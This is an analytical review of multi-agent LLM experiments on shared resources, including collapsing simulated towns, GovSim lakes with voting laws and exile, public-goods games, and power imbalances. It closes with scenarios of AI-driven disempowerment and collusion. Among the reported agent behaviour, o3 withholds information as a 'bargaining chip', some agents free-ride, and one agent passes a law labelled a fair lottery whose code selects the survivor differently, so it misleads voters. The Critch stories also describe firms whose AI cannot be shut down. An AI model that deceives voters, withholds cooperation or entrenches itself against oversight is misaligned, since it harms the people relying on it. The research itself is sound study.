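Much happened in the towns, but they are weak experiments. In the first series, the published figures come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each version several times and that the general outcome stayed the same, but they do not say how many times or how much the numbers varied. In the second series, according to Inc. Russia, each town ran only once, and the researchers warned that the results show what can happen but not how often.

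Some of the published counts also disagree. Akkil and colleagues reported 352 crimes in the mixed town in the company's online account, but 237 explicit violations in their paper. A table lists 28 fires lit by one agent, Flora, but the account of Flora's arson campaign lists 56. The counts may differ for a good reason, such as a different way of counting failed attempts, but comparisons that depend on small differences in these numbers aren't reliable.

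Most of the models in the first series were cheap versions, which Akkil and colleagues chose because running ten agents for 15 days takes a lot of computing. The Grok version had its reasoning turned off. We therefore can't infer from the two extinctions how the best models of the time would have behaved.

The disorder came partly from the agents' instructions. According to the prompt, agents could restore their influence by asserting social dominance, for example by punching, though physical violence was a crime. The conflict mediator's job was to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontation. Another agent was instructed to take what it could.

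The rules also made idleness fatal. In ordinary use, an idle software agent usually waits for a task, but in Emergence World it dies. This makes the towns a better model of people, who have to eat, than of most AI systems. It also means that an extinction may show only that the agents failed to use one tool in time, whereas villagers with the same lack of initiative would probably still have eaten.

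Emergence AI built the platform, wrote the roles, ran the towns and judged the results. It also concluded that formally verified safety systems must become a foundation of autonomous AI. This does not make the figures wrong, and the company published its prompts, so anyone can check where energy came from. But a rerun by an outside team would be more persuasive than more towns run by the company.

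Akkil and colleagues misclassified at least one town. They labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction", which their own definitions reserve for a town whose population is intact, but every agent in it had died. By the same definitions it was a "collapse", because the share of agents still working fell below half before the 15 days were up. Someone who read only the label would wrongly think that the agents had survived and that the town's main problem was low turnout at elections.

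A fairly cheap experiment could separate group failure from individual failure. Researchers could first place one GPT-5-mini agent among nine scripted neighbours that always vote for deserving pitches and answer requests for credits. If the agent starved, its own behaviour would be the cause. They could then place one careful scripted agent among nine that run on GPT-5-mini. If that agent spent its three credits sensibly, entered every competition, asked for help and still starved, the cause would be its neighbours' failure to act.

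## Whether larger groups or more capable agents do better

The simulations of lakes, energy reserves and towns each had four to ten agents, many of them running on small, cheap models. If the agents failed because they planned badly, better models should solve the problem. But free riding and doubt usually get worse as a group grows, and a more capable agent may just see sooner what it can gain by shirking.

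### From four players to hundreds

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked language models for strategies instead of moves, because running hundreds of agents is expensive if each has to consult a model before every move. A model described a strategy in words and then wrote a short program to carry it out. The researchers requested some strategies that served the group and others that were selfish. The programs then played each other in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256. They couldn't communicate, and after each round each program received the number of others that had cooperated but not which ones.

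They played three games, usually for 20 rounds. One was a public-goods game in which the organiser doubled all contributions. In another, the group averted a disaster if at least half its members contributed. In the third, each player took either a modest share of a common stock or twice as much. If everyone took the modest share, the stock grew back completely, and each player earned 40 over the game. If everyone took double, they used up the stock in the first round and earned 4 each.

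The rules of this third game show why group size matters. Suppose one player takes double the modest share in every round while all the others keep to it.

| Group size | Earnings of the player who takes double | Earnings of each other player |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 23 |
| 64 | 79 | 39 |

In the group of four, the greedy player gains little and nearly halves everyone else's income. In the group of 64, it almost doubles its own income and reduces each other player's by less than one unit over the whole game. Olson's argument about large groups therefore applies to these programs. The other players have little reason to respond, and each would gain far more by copying the greedy player.

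But large groups didn't always fail. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, groups of only collective strategies preserved most of the stock's value at every size. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in groups of four even when all of them were selfish, but in groups of 64 its collective strategies achieved only about half of what was possible.

Some large groups failed because their members made incompatible plans. In the first version of the study, GPT-5 Mini's programs did very badly in the disaster game in groups of 16 or more. Some of them assumed a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds. Nobody had agreed to this, so the other programs didn't follow it, and those that had assumed a rota stopped contributing to punish them. The rota could have worked if all the players had known about it.

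### When users copy what works

Willis and colleagues also simulated people choosing AI assistants. Each simulated user picked a model and asked it for either a collective or a selfish strategy. Users tended to copy others whose agents earned more, and occasionally changed at random. The table shows the results after about 2,000 generations, with welfare measured from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

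| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the disaster game, groups of 64 with a selfish majority never averted the disaster, so the 23% reflects only what their members had kept back, not partial success.

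Small groups protect cooperators partly because cooperators are more likely to end up only with each other by chance, which is when collective strategies earn most. If half of all users choose these strategies, a collective agent in a group of four has a one-in-eight chance that the other three are collective too. In a group of 64 the chance is practically zero, so users rarely see a fully cooperative group doing well and have little reason to copy its strategies.

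The simulation leaves out most of what helps real groups cooperate. Users cared only about earnings, and their agents had no way to identify a cheat, build a reputation or agree on a rule. Willis and colleagues presented the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. The results are good evidence that copying success can ruin a large anonymous group, but they don't show that a large group with institutions would fail.

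A group's size can affect its outcome even when no member has a reason to cheat. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) studied the naming game, in which random pairs of agents each pick a word and earn a reward if they match. According to NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, groups built from the same model could settle on opposite outcomes just because one group was larger. The effect didn't grow steadily with size, so a test with ten agents may not predict what a hundred will do. The university City St George's noted that the experiment measured a mismatch between the agents' own preferences and the group's choice, in a deliberately simple setting. Choosing the wrong word harms nobody, but a group can also get stuck with a bad convention. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling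 Them To*, the researcher De Marzo described groups that reached a bad state by conforming and didn't recover when the original conditions returned.

### Seven cars and too few chargers

Johnson (2026) argued in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that the effect of more intelligent agents depends on how scarce a resource is. In his experiment, seven agents compete for a limited number of places, like seven electric cars sharing a few chargers. In each round, every agent either tries for a place or holds back, and the system overloads if too many try. The agents don't know how many places or rivals there are.

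Each agent uses a very small language model, which reads how many agents tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A separate program turns this prediction into a probability, q, that there will be room for everyone who tries. The agent then tries with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

where p is its disposition. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of room, an agent with p = 1 follows it and tries 80% of the time. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite and tries 20% of the time.

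"Intelligence" has an unusual meaning in this study. The simplest agents ignore forecasts and try for a place at random, at a rate equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. Johnson then added different language models, the ability to change p in response to results, and the ability to sense and join groups of similar agents. The most advanced groups overloaded the system more often than the simplest ones when there were places for fewer than about half the agents, but almost never overloaded it when there were places for more. This threshold was about the same with 7, 11 and 15 agents.

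Seven of the simplest agents overload the system about 32% of the time with two chargers and about 36% of the time with five. The advanced agents tend to split into two opposing blocs of three, plus one agent that belongs to neither. When one bloc tries to charge, the other usually holds back. This works with five chargers, which can take the three or four cars that try to charge, but two chargers are too few for even one bloc. When chargers are scarce, being able to sense groups helps somewhat because it stops even larger ones from forming.

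There are two reasons for caution about the turning point. The simplest agents had an unfair advantage because their rule already contained the right average rate, which the other agents had to discover. The scoring was also odd, since an agent gained a point for trying when there was room or holding back during an overload, and lost a point otherwise. The table gives the highest total score the seven agents could reach in a round.

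| | Two chargers | Five chargers |
|---|---|---|
| Without an overload | −3 (two try) | +3 (five try) |
| With an overload | +1 (three try) | −5 (six try) |

With two chargers, the agents' total score is higher when the system overloads than when two cars charge successfully. With three, the best totals with and without an overload are equal, and with four or more, the agents score more by avoiding one. The scoring therefore stops favouring an overload when there are chargers for about half the cars, which is also where Johnson found that more intelligence began to help. Agents that learned from these scores may simply have learned what the scores rewarded. A real driver gets no benefit from staying away from a jammed charging station, so the same threshold may not apply to real cars.

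Johnson also reported that some individuals did well while the system failed. With one place available, the most advanced agents overloaded the system about 92% of the time, yet those that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds. They must have won most of those rounds by holding back during an overload rather than by getting the place.

### Models trained to reason

Johnson's agents didn't reason about the game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Seven agents running on the same model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round they received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members couldn't. Each member received an equal share of 1.6 times their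 group's total contributions.

The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
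| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models. If all seven agents join the same group, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 to the giver. One o1-mini agent wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct for a single round. When the researchers raised the multiplier to 2.5, o1-mini gave even less, an average of 1.4 tokens. A token still returned only about 0.36 to the giver, so a selfish player had no reason to contribute.

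But these results don't show that reasoning itself causes free riding. Average contributions from o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, although the high setting had only one run and its agents' contributions varied widely. Developers had also trained the reasoning models differently from the others. And o1-mini's free riding fell from 69% to 46% when the researchers described the game as a community project, though this was also a single run.

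The prompts didn't specify whether agents should maximise their own earnings or the group's, so each agent's aim depended on its model. If all the agents chose selfishly and contributed nothing, each would earn 40 tokens a round, modestly less than the 52 it would earn if everyone contributed everything.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that removed the temptation to free ride. Each of ten agents always had two tasks. Each task required four pieces of information, and agents needed pieces that others held. A public directory showed who held each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

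A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for every missing piece, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished. To find out why language models did worse, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests, and the agents decided whether to share. In the other, the system answered every request, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows each model's output as a percentage of 204.

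| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The best evidence of deliberate withholding comes from o3. Its performance fell from almost perfect to very bad when it had to share information. About 39% of its private notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled its output.

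The evidence against o3-mini is weaker, although Yadav and colleagues put it in the same class. It answered most requests in the normal game, and its notes hardly ever mentioned withholding. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the automatic requests began, possibly because the number of messages confused it. GPT-5-mini gained more from a three-step instruction to request, send and submit than from the bonus, so it may have partly misunderstood what to do.

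Neither free riding nor doubt about the others explains these failures, because a sender loses nothing by sharing information, whatever the others do. Agents that tried to trade information had mistaken a shared task for a market. This supports the view that failure sometimes needs a further cause, in this case a misunderstanding of the task.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between general capability and output across all eight models, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, while o3 did far worse than o3-mini.

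When the number of agents doubled to 20, Gemini 2.5 Pro's output fell from 79% to 73% of what was possible, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 65% to 51%, and o3's hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1's output fell by about half but varied greatly between runs. The study describes a much sharper loss of efficiency, but it appears to have calculated efficiency differently for the two group sizes.

### What a better reasoner notices

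These findings needn't conflict, because a good reasoner can reach different conclusions in different games. In the public-goods game, an agent that cares only about its own payoff in the current round should give nothing, while one that cares about the group's total should give everything, since each token given becomes 1.6. More reasoning makes an agent more likely to find the choice that suits its aim, but doesn't determine what that aim is.

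On a shared lake, foresight can lead even a selfish agent to hold back, so better reasoning can prevent a collapse caused by shortsightedness. But in the energy-reserve experiment, more reasoning helped Gemini's agents and not Grok's or GPT's.

The same distinction helps to explain why, in the first version of the study by Willis and colleagues, newer models tended to produce worse results than older ones when users asked for exploitative strategies. The older Mistral 7B wrote much the same strategies whichever attitude the prompt requested, so its groups may have done better partly because it was bad at following instructions to exploit others. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best in the public-goods game, and its groups did well even when every user asked for exploitation.

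Poor planning is therefore likely to be temporary, at least where foresight gives each agent a reason to hold back. But the temptation to cheat in a large, anonymous group comes from the payoffs. A more capable agent may understand those payoffs better, and will still be tempted unless it cares about the group or can help to change the rules.

### Which models the studies used

Guzman Piedrahita's team ran their experiments between January and March 2025, with models that are now old. Yadav's team used models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Johnson's own experiments used GPT-2, from 2019, and other models of similar size. To check larger models, Johnson cited work by Mori and others with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported that the more capable models did worse in the same game. The later version of the study by Willis's team used more recent models,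 but only small versions built for speed and low cost.

Emergence AI's second series of towns used newer and larger models, but each town had only ten agents, so we can't infer from these results how such models would behave in groups of hundreds.

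## Whether agents can make and keep the rules that would save them

Most of the agents that emptied a lake or drained a reserve in these experiments had no way to make a rule that bound anyone else. If agents save themselves once they can make such rules, the earlier groups failed because they had no way to organise, but if agents still fail with that ability, enough time and a rule that would work, the cause is in the agents themselves.

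Rehm built GovSim-SelfGovern, his version of the GovSim lake, to provide that channel. As before, five copies of one model each need 7 tonnes of fish a round to survive. He compared groups that could both talk and pass laws with the groups described earlier, which could only talk.

### Laws written as programs

After each round's catch, the agents discuss the lake and may propose laws, each written as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, set the penalty for exceeding a cap, move resources between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game, which Rehm calls exile. A law can't create resources, cap anyone's catch so low that they must starve, or remove the last agent.

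The platform tests each proposal on a copy of the game. If the program breaks one of these limits, its author sees the error and gets two chances to fix it. The agents then read a one-sentence summary of each valid law and a list of its immediate effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

By default, an agent that exceeds its cap loses the whole excess. Nobody has to patrol the lake or give up resources to punish a neighbour, so the second-order problem disappears once a law has passed. Törbel's villagers never had enforcement this easy or certain.

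Rehm tested eight models on three lakes, running each model five times per lake, so each figure in the table is out of 40 runs. The first lake keeps its full size, while the other two shrink over the first few rounds. A run counts as free of starvation if it lasts all twelve rounds and nobody starves, even if the group exiled someone.

| Lake | Tonnes it can finally replace each round (five agents need 35) | Runs free of starvation, talk only | Runs free of starvation, with laws | Runs with any survivor, talk only | Runs with any survivor, with laws |
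|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 50 | 21 | 30 | 29 | 34 |
| Barely enough | 32.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Too small | 28 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

On the ample lake, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most. Its groups emptied the lake in all five talk-only runs, but with laws, four of the five runs were free of starvation. The earlier failures were therefore not due to a fixed inability to share a lake. But writing a law also makes an agent work out how much everyone can safely catch, so better arithmetic may explain part of the gain, as it may have when Piatti and colleagues added their sentence about everyone's catches. GPT-5.4 Nano's groups went from four successes to five without passing any laws, and Mistral Small 4's groups fell from three successes to one. The overall rise from 21 to 30 could also be chance, since it was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for making six comparisons.

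The lake with barely enough fish is a harder test, because the agents had to save the surplus of the first few rounds to cover the later shortage. Laws helped the groups last slightly longer, 8.6 rounds on average instead of 7.4, but no more of them avoided starvation. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups lasted eight rounds in every run, exactly as they had without laws. They could talk and make rules, and enforcement was free, so a lack of means to organise doesn't explain their deaths. However, the instructions for writing laws describe a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and although the agents could see its current capacity, they may not have realised how far it would shrink.

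### A lake too small for five

The smallest lake fails the first condition of the four-part test, because no law could have fed all five agents from it. The group could still have avoided losing everyone, since four agents need exactly the 28 tonnes that the lake can replace. If the agents had drawn lots at the start, each would have had an 80% chance of staying. An agent that expected everyone to starve otherwise should have preferred that lottery. But the agent that lost the draw would then have had no selfish reason to keep the bargain.

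The agents often proposed exile and almost never approved it. The table covers the 2,171 valid laws that they proposed across the three lakes.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the ballot naming who would go | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile, with nobody removed yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |
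| Other | 2.5% | 18.5% |

On the smallest lake, agents voted on 118 exile laws that named who would go. Because 91 of these would have removed at least two agents at once, it would be unfair to conclude that agents let the group die to spare one member. The agents that a law would remove voted for it 6% of the time, and those it would spare voted for it 18% of the time.

One of the 91 passed, by three votes to two. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed removing four of the five members, including itself, when the stock was very low, and three of the four agents removed voted for it. Of the runs with ordinary voting on the smallest lake, only this one finished without starvation. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code selected the member to keep by time spent in the game. Voters saw only the summary and the effects, so they couldn't have checked how the code made the selection.

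Rehm then changed one thing at a time on the smallest lake, again with 40 runs for each change. When the agents reasoned at length before proposing and voting, 11 runs were free of starvation, and in all 11 the group had reduced its membership. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, only six runs were free of starvation. Agents with this power passed fewer laws than the voting groups did, so the need for a vote wasn't the only obstacle to passing laws.

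The last change was to put 100 units in the treasury at the start. The agents could see this reserve, but nobody could use it until the group passed a law to share it out. Eleven of the 40 runs had no starvation, and all five agents survived in ten of those. In 27 runs nobody reached the end, although losing the whole group was now clearly avoidable.

Those 27 runs come closer to passing the four-part test than the runs without a reserve, because the members needed a joint decision and had the means to make one. But results varied widely between models. Groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents kept everyone alive in all five runs, while groups of GPT-5.4 Nano agents never produced a valid law, much as the agents in the GPT-5-mini town never used their town hall. Since both models had the same lake, treasury and voting rules, the failures seem to be due to the limited abilities of particular models.

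On the smallest lake, voting groups that passed a law early avoided starvation more often. Groups that passed their first law in the opening round avoided it in 20 of 66 runs, compared with 4 of 24 for those that passed it in the next two rounds and none of 30 for those that waited longer or never passed one. The timing itself may not have saved them, since groups that legislate early may simply be more competent.

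### How the ballot puts the question

To find out why agents reject exile, Rehm ran separate ballots on a fixed law that removed one named agent, either the voter or another member, from a five-member fishery. He varied how scarce the fish were and added different notes to the start of the prompt. The table gives the share of votes in favour. The last column covers only the harshest setting, in which the lake could provide at most 364 tonnes over twelve rounds and five agents needed 420.

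| Added note | Votes to remove another agent, all settings | Votes to remove oneself, all settings | Votes to remove oneself, harshest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 34% |
| Duty to the community | 56% | 51% | 91% |
| Put your own survival first | 63% | 1% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 40% | 8% | 23% |
| Removal requires a proven offence and a warning | 23% | 5% | 14% |

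Rehm attributes the swing from 2.5% to 91% to the note about duty, which is a short paragraph, although Rehm calls it "a single sentence of framing". The note also endorses removing members and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded" through the group's survival, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Even so, agents that change their votes this much don't seem to have a settled view about sacrifice. Procedure also affected their votes more than death did. The note about proof and warnings cut support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while the note about the victim's death cut it by only 10.

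The layout of the ballot also affected how agents voted. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed the stock level that would trigger an exile. When the exile was immediate and the ballot named the victim, 8% of votes were in favour. When the exile would happen only if the stock fell further, and the ballot named no one, support rose to 55%. Two-thirds of the agents mentioned the exile when explaining their votes on the deferred law, so most of them had noticed it.

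People may also find it easier to accept a rule before they know whom it will hurt. But Rehm's voters could have worked out who was at risk, because the ballot listed every agent's catch and one agent's was too low. Some of the rejections are therefore better evidence of how the platform presented exile than of whether the agents could agree to it.

### Norms that depend on the members

Rehm's platform enforced every law, whereas *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves enforcement to the agents. Its agents also fish a shared stock and starve if they catch too little, but they aren't given a formula linking their effort to their income, so they have to learn from their own results and from how others fare. They can pay to punish one another. Each round they propose norms in ordinary language and vote for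 one, which everyone then receives.

Gupta and colleagues gave some agents a selfish starting attitude, such as catching as much as possible while fish were plentiful, and others an altruistic one, such as preserving the lake for future generations. Each run ended when an agent died, the fish stock collapsed, or 50 rounds had passed. For three models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B), they switched off imitation of successful agents, voting on norms, or both.

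| What the agents could do | Average rounds before the run ended |
|---|---|
| Neither imitate nor vote | 16.2 |
| Imitate only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Imitate and vote | About 23, implied by the other averages |

A shared norm therefore helped even though no program enforced it. Voting alone worked best for groups that began selfish, which lasted 38 rounds on average. Imitation probably helped less because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the fish run out. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted only about 17 rounds, while the other two models' groups averaged 32, so the same institution again suited some models better than others.

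Groups could also die from too much restraint. Where fish grew back quickly, some groups of smaller models with altruistic norms caught too little and starved. They needed a norm for how much to eat as well as how much to leave.

### One member with more power

Agents may find it harder to protect a resource when one of them can take more than the rest. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of $120. Each copy could take up to $30 a round, and whatever they left then doubled, up to $120. If they left less than $12, the pool was gone. Each copy earned a third of a point for every dollar it took and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool.

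In one version, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same limit as they did. In another, a "king" chose last and could take everything that remained. In a harsher version, the king also announced the size of the pool beforehand and could lie about it. For six of the eleven models Borah tested, the table shows in how many of five runs the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

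| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy kings mostly reduced their own earnings. If each of the other three agents takes $15, $75 is left. A king that takes all $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. A king that takes $15 earns 20 points that round and lets the pool refill, so it can earn 240 points over twelve rounds. The models could generally reason this way, and in separate tests they chose the sustainable strategy over immediate gain at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o mini also identified a sustainable catch in all 50 questions, yet its groups with a king lost the pool within a round or two.

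A king that empties the pool isn't a bad actor under the four-part test, because the rules allow it to take everything. But these collapses fail the last condition, since a king facing moderate neighbours could have preserved its income just by taking less. They also don't show whether the other agents could have organised against a king, because those agents had no way to talk, punish the king or remove it.

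The political economist James Cox, working with Ostrom and James Walker, ran the human experiment that Borah copied, with 280 people in groups of four. According to Borah, unequal power pushed people towards Hardin's tragedy as well, though some of the smaller models took three to four times as much as human kings did. The people played only once, and a selfish king with no next round does best to take everything, so greed made more sense for the human kings than for agents with twelve rounds to play.

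### Pledges and contracts

Agents may cooperate more readily under a rule that can leave everyone better off than under exile, which requires somebody to lose. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements of the first kind in four games for two or three players, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. Six models played in every combination, each prompted to maximise its own points.

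Without any arrangement, the newer models almost always defected. The researchers then tested three arrangements. In the first, agents played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In the second, they changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record. In the third, they could hand their decisions to a mediator, a program with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone else has also handed over their decision. This resembles the conditional pledge that would protect households at the dyke from working alone.

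The fourth arrangement was a contract in which players agree to payments that depend on what they do. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that if only one of them works on the muddy lane, the one who stays home pays 2 to the one who works alone. Each then does better by working, whatever the other does. The agents wrote the proposals for both mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

In the table, 0% is the result when everyone defects, and 100% is the result when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

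| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their own record | 32% | – |
| New partners, with a fuller record | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In most of the games, 70–90% of votes on mediators and contracts produced at least one proposal that every agent approved. The votes on exile went very differently. Agents can agree on rules, and they do so readily when a rule benefits everyone and a program guarantees it. Selection also helped in these games, whereas copying success ruined the large anonymous groups that Willis and colleagues studied. But two or three players can agree much more easily than 64, and Tewolde and colleagues left open who would enforce a contract outside the game.

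GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also often failed to choose the better result without help in a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by cheating. Contracts were the only arrangement that didn't fix this for GPT-4o and the small Qwen model, perhaps because they made an easy game look complicated.

### Talk and punishment among people and agents

The closest human comparison is the laboratory fishery that Ostrom, Walker and Gardner studied, where people did best when they talked, chose their own fines and then imposed them. Similarly, Rehm found that agents on the ample lake did better when they could turn discussion into a binding law. Talk alone seems to help agents less than it helped the people in the laboratory, since the monthly discussion in the original GovSim had only a small and uncertain effect on how long the resource lasted.

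Punishment works less well among AI agents than among people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a public-goods game in which agents could pay to punish each other after seeing what everyone had given. Being able to punish did not increase cooperation, and agents that gave more were punished more. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, the students mostly punished people who gave less than average.

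Revenge may explain why Herrmann's players in some cities also punished generous members, but it doesn't explain what the agents did. Being punished in one round had almost no connection with punishing others in the next, and the models that most often punished generous members already did so in the first round. Changing the name of the punishment didn't change whom they punished either. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reasoning models tended to avoid paying to punish at all, even though the agents had a separate allowance for it.

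Reputation also works differently among agents than among people. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to give more when third parties returned their help than when the recipient did. Their agents did the reverse, and cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers with no record. Because these agents would often have punished a good reputation, they could not rely on gossip to reward cooperation as a village can.

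### A village of copies

Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model, which makes their votes less useful as a check on mistakes. If five voters each have a 70% chance of recognising that a law would work, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time. When Rehm repeated his fixed ballots without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave the same answer every time it saw the same version. Five human villagers would have different experiences, and one might have seen a lake run dry before.

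Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in their agents' norms. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with very similar norms, while the norms of those running on Llama models varied more. How much the norms varied depended more on the model than on whether the agents had begun selfish or altruistic.

Copies might have less reason to doubt one another, because an agent that knows the others are copies can expect them to choose much as it does. That helps only while they are in the same position. In seven of the eight models Rehm tested, agents were less willing to vote for an exile law they had proposed if the ballot named them for exile rather than another member. Qwen 3.5 122B's agents supported their own proposals 85% of the time when a copy would be exiled and 3% of the time when they would be exiled themselves.

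Mixing different models doesn't necessarily make a group wiser. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often refused to use the mediator that the players had just chosen, which lowered everyone's results. A group of copies of one model has no weaker member to spoil a good agreement, but if that model is weak, every member has the same weakness.

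## Whether people and firms building AI are in such a situation now

The agents on Rehm's lake and in the simulated towns could destroy only their own small worlds. Some researchers think AI could ruin real people in much the same way, without anyone intending it, because the people who build and use it have to compete with each other.

### A chain of automated firms

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" refers to a world with many powerful AI systems and no dominant one.

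His first story begins with software that helps manage companies by reading their accounts and messages and recommending more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction and utilities, increasingly trade with each other. Together with robotic factories, they can soon make almost anything without buying from anyone else. One of them develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms' human workers have retired on generous terms.

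For a long time this looks like prosperity. Goods are so cheap that courts, which judge companies by their effect on consumers, find no harm. The firms stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they would have audited. By the time people are certain that the firms aren't working in their interest, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms keep producing and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

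Critch then changed the details, but each version ends in extinction. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand better reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries must do the same or fall behind. Critch argued that stopping any one company wouldn't help, because competition would push another into its place. He compared this to a group of people who keep walking to a restaurant even if one of them wanders off.

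However, competition only partly explains how the stories end. A firm whose software served its owners could be just as automated and efficient, and it's hard to see why it would use up the air they breathe. Critch's firms do so partly because nobody understands their software's real objectives, which training has shaped to reward productive business practices. People also recognise the danger too late. The stories therefore describe a failure of collective action combined with faulty software and a mistaken belief. Critch thought that better-designed systems and less competitive pressure were probably both necessary.

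*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part. A government that relies on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy enough to work. If most of its revenue came from automated firms, it would have less reason to keep them healthy. Each employer or ministry might gain by replacing people with AI, while people as a whole lost the means to object. But this is a prediction, and some governments that rely largely on oil revenue still look after their citizens.

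### Agents that work for different owners

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues divided the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Conflict, which includes free riding, arises when their goals differ. Agents collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense.

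*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for an Australian government department, classifies groups of agents by who can make rules for them. Suppose hundreds of shopping agents overload a supplier's website by checking its stock every second. If one company runs all the agents, it can slow them down. If several companies run them in a marketplace with agreed rules, they can negotiate a limit, but none of them can impose one. On the open internet, the companies have no common authority, and one that slows its own agents may let its rivals' agents buy first.

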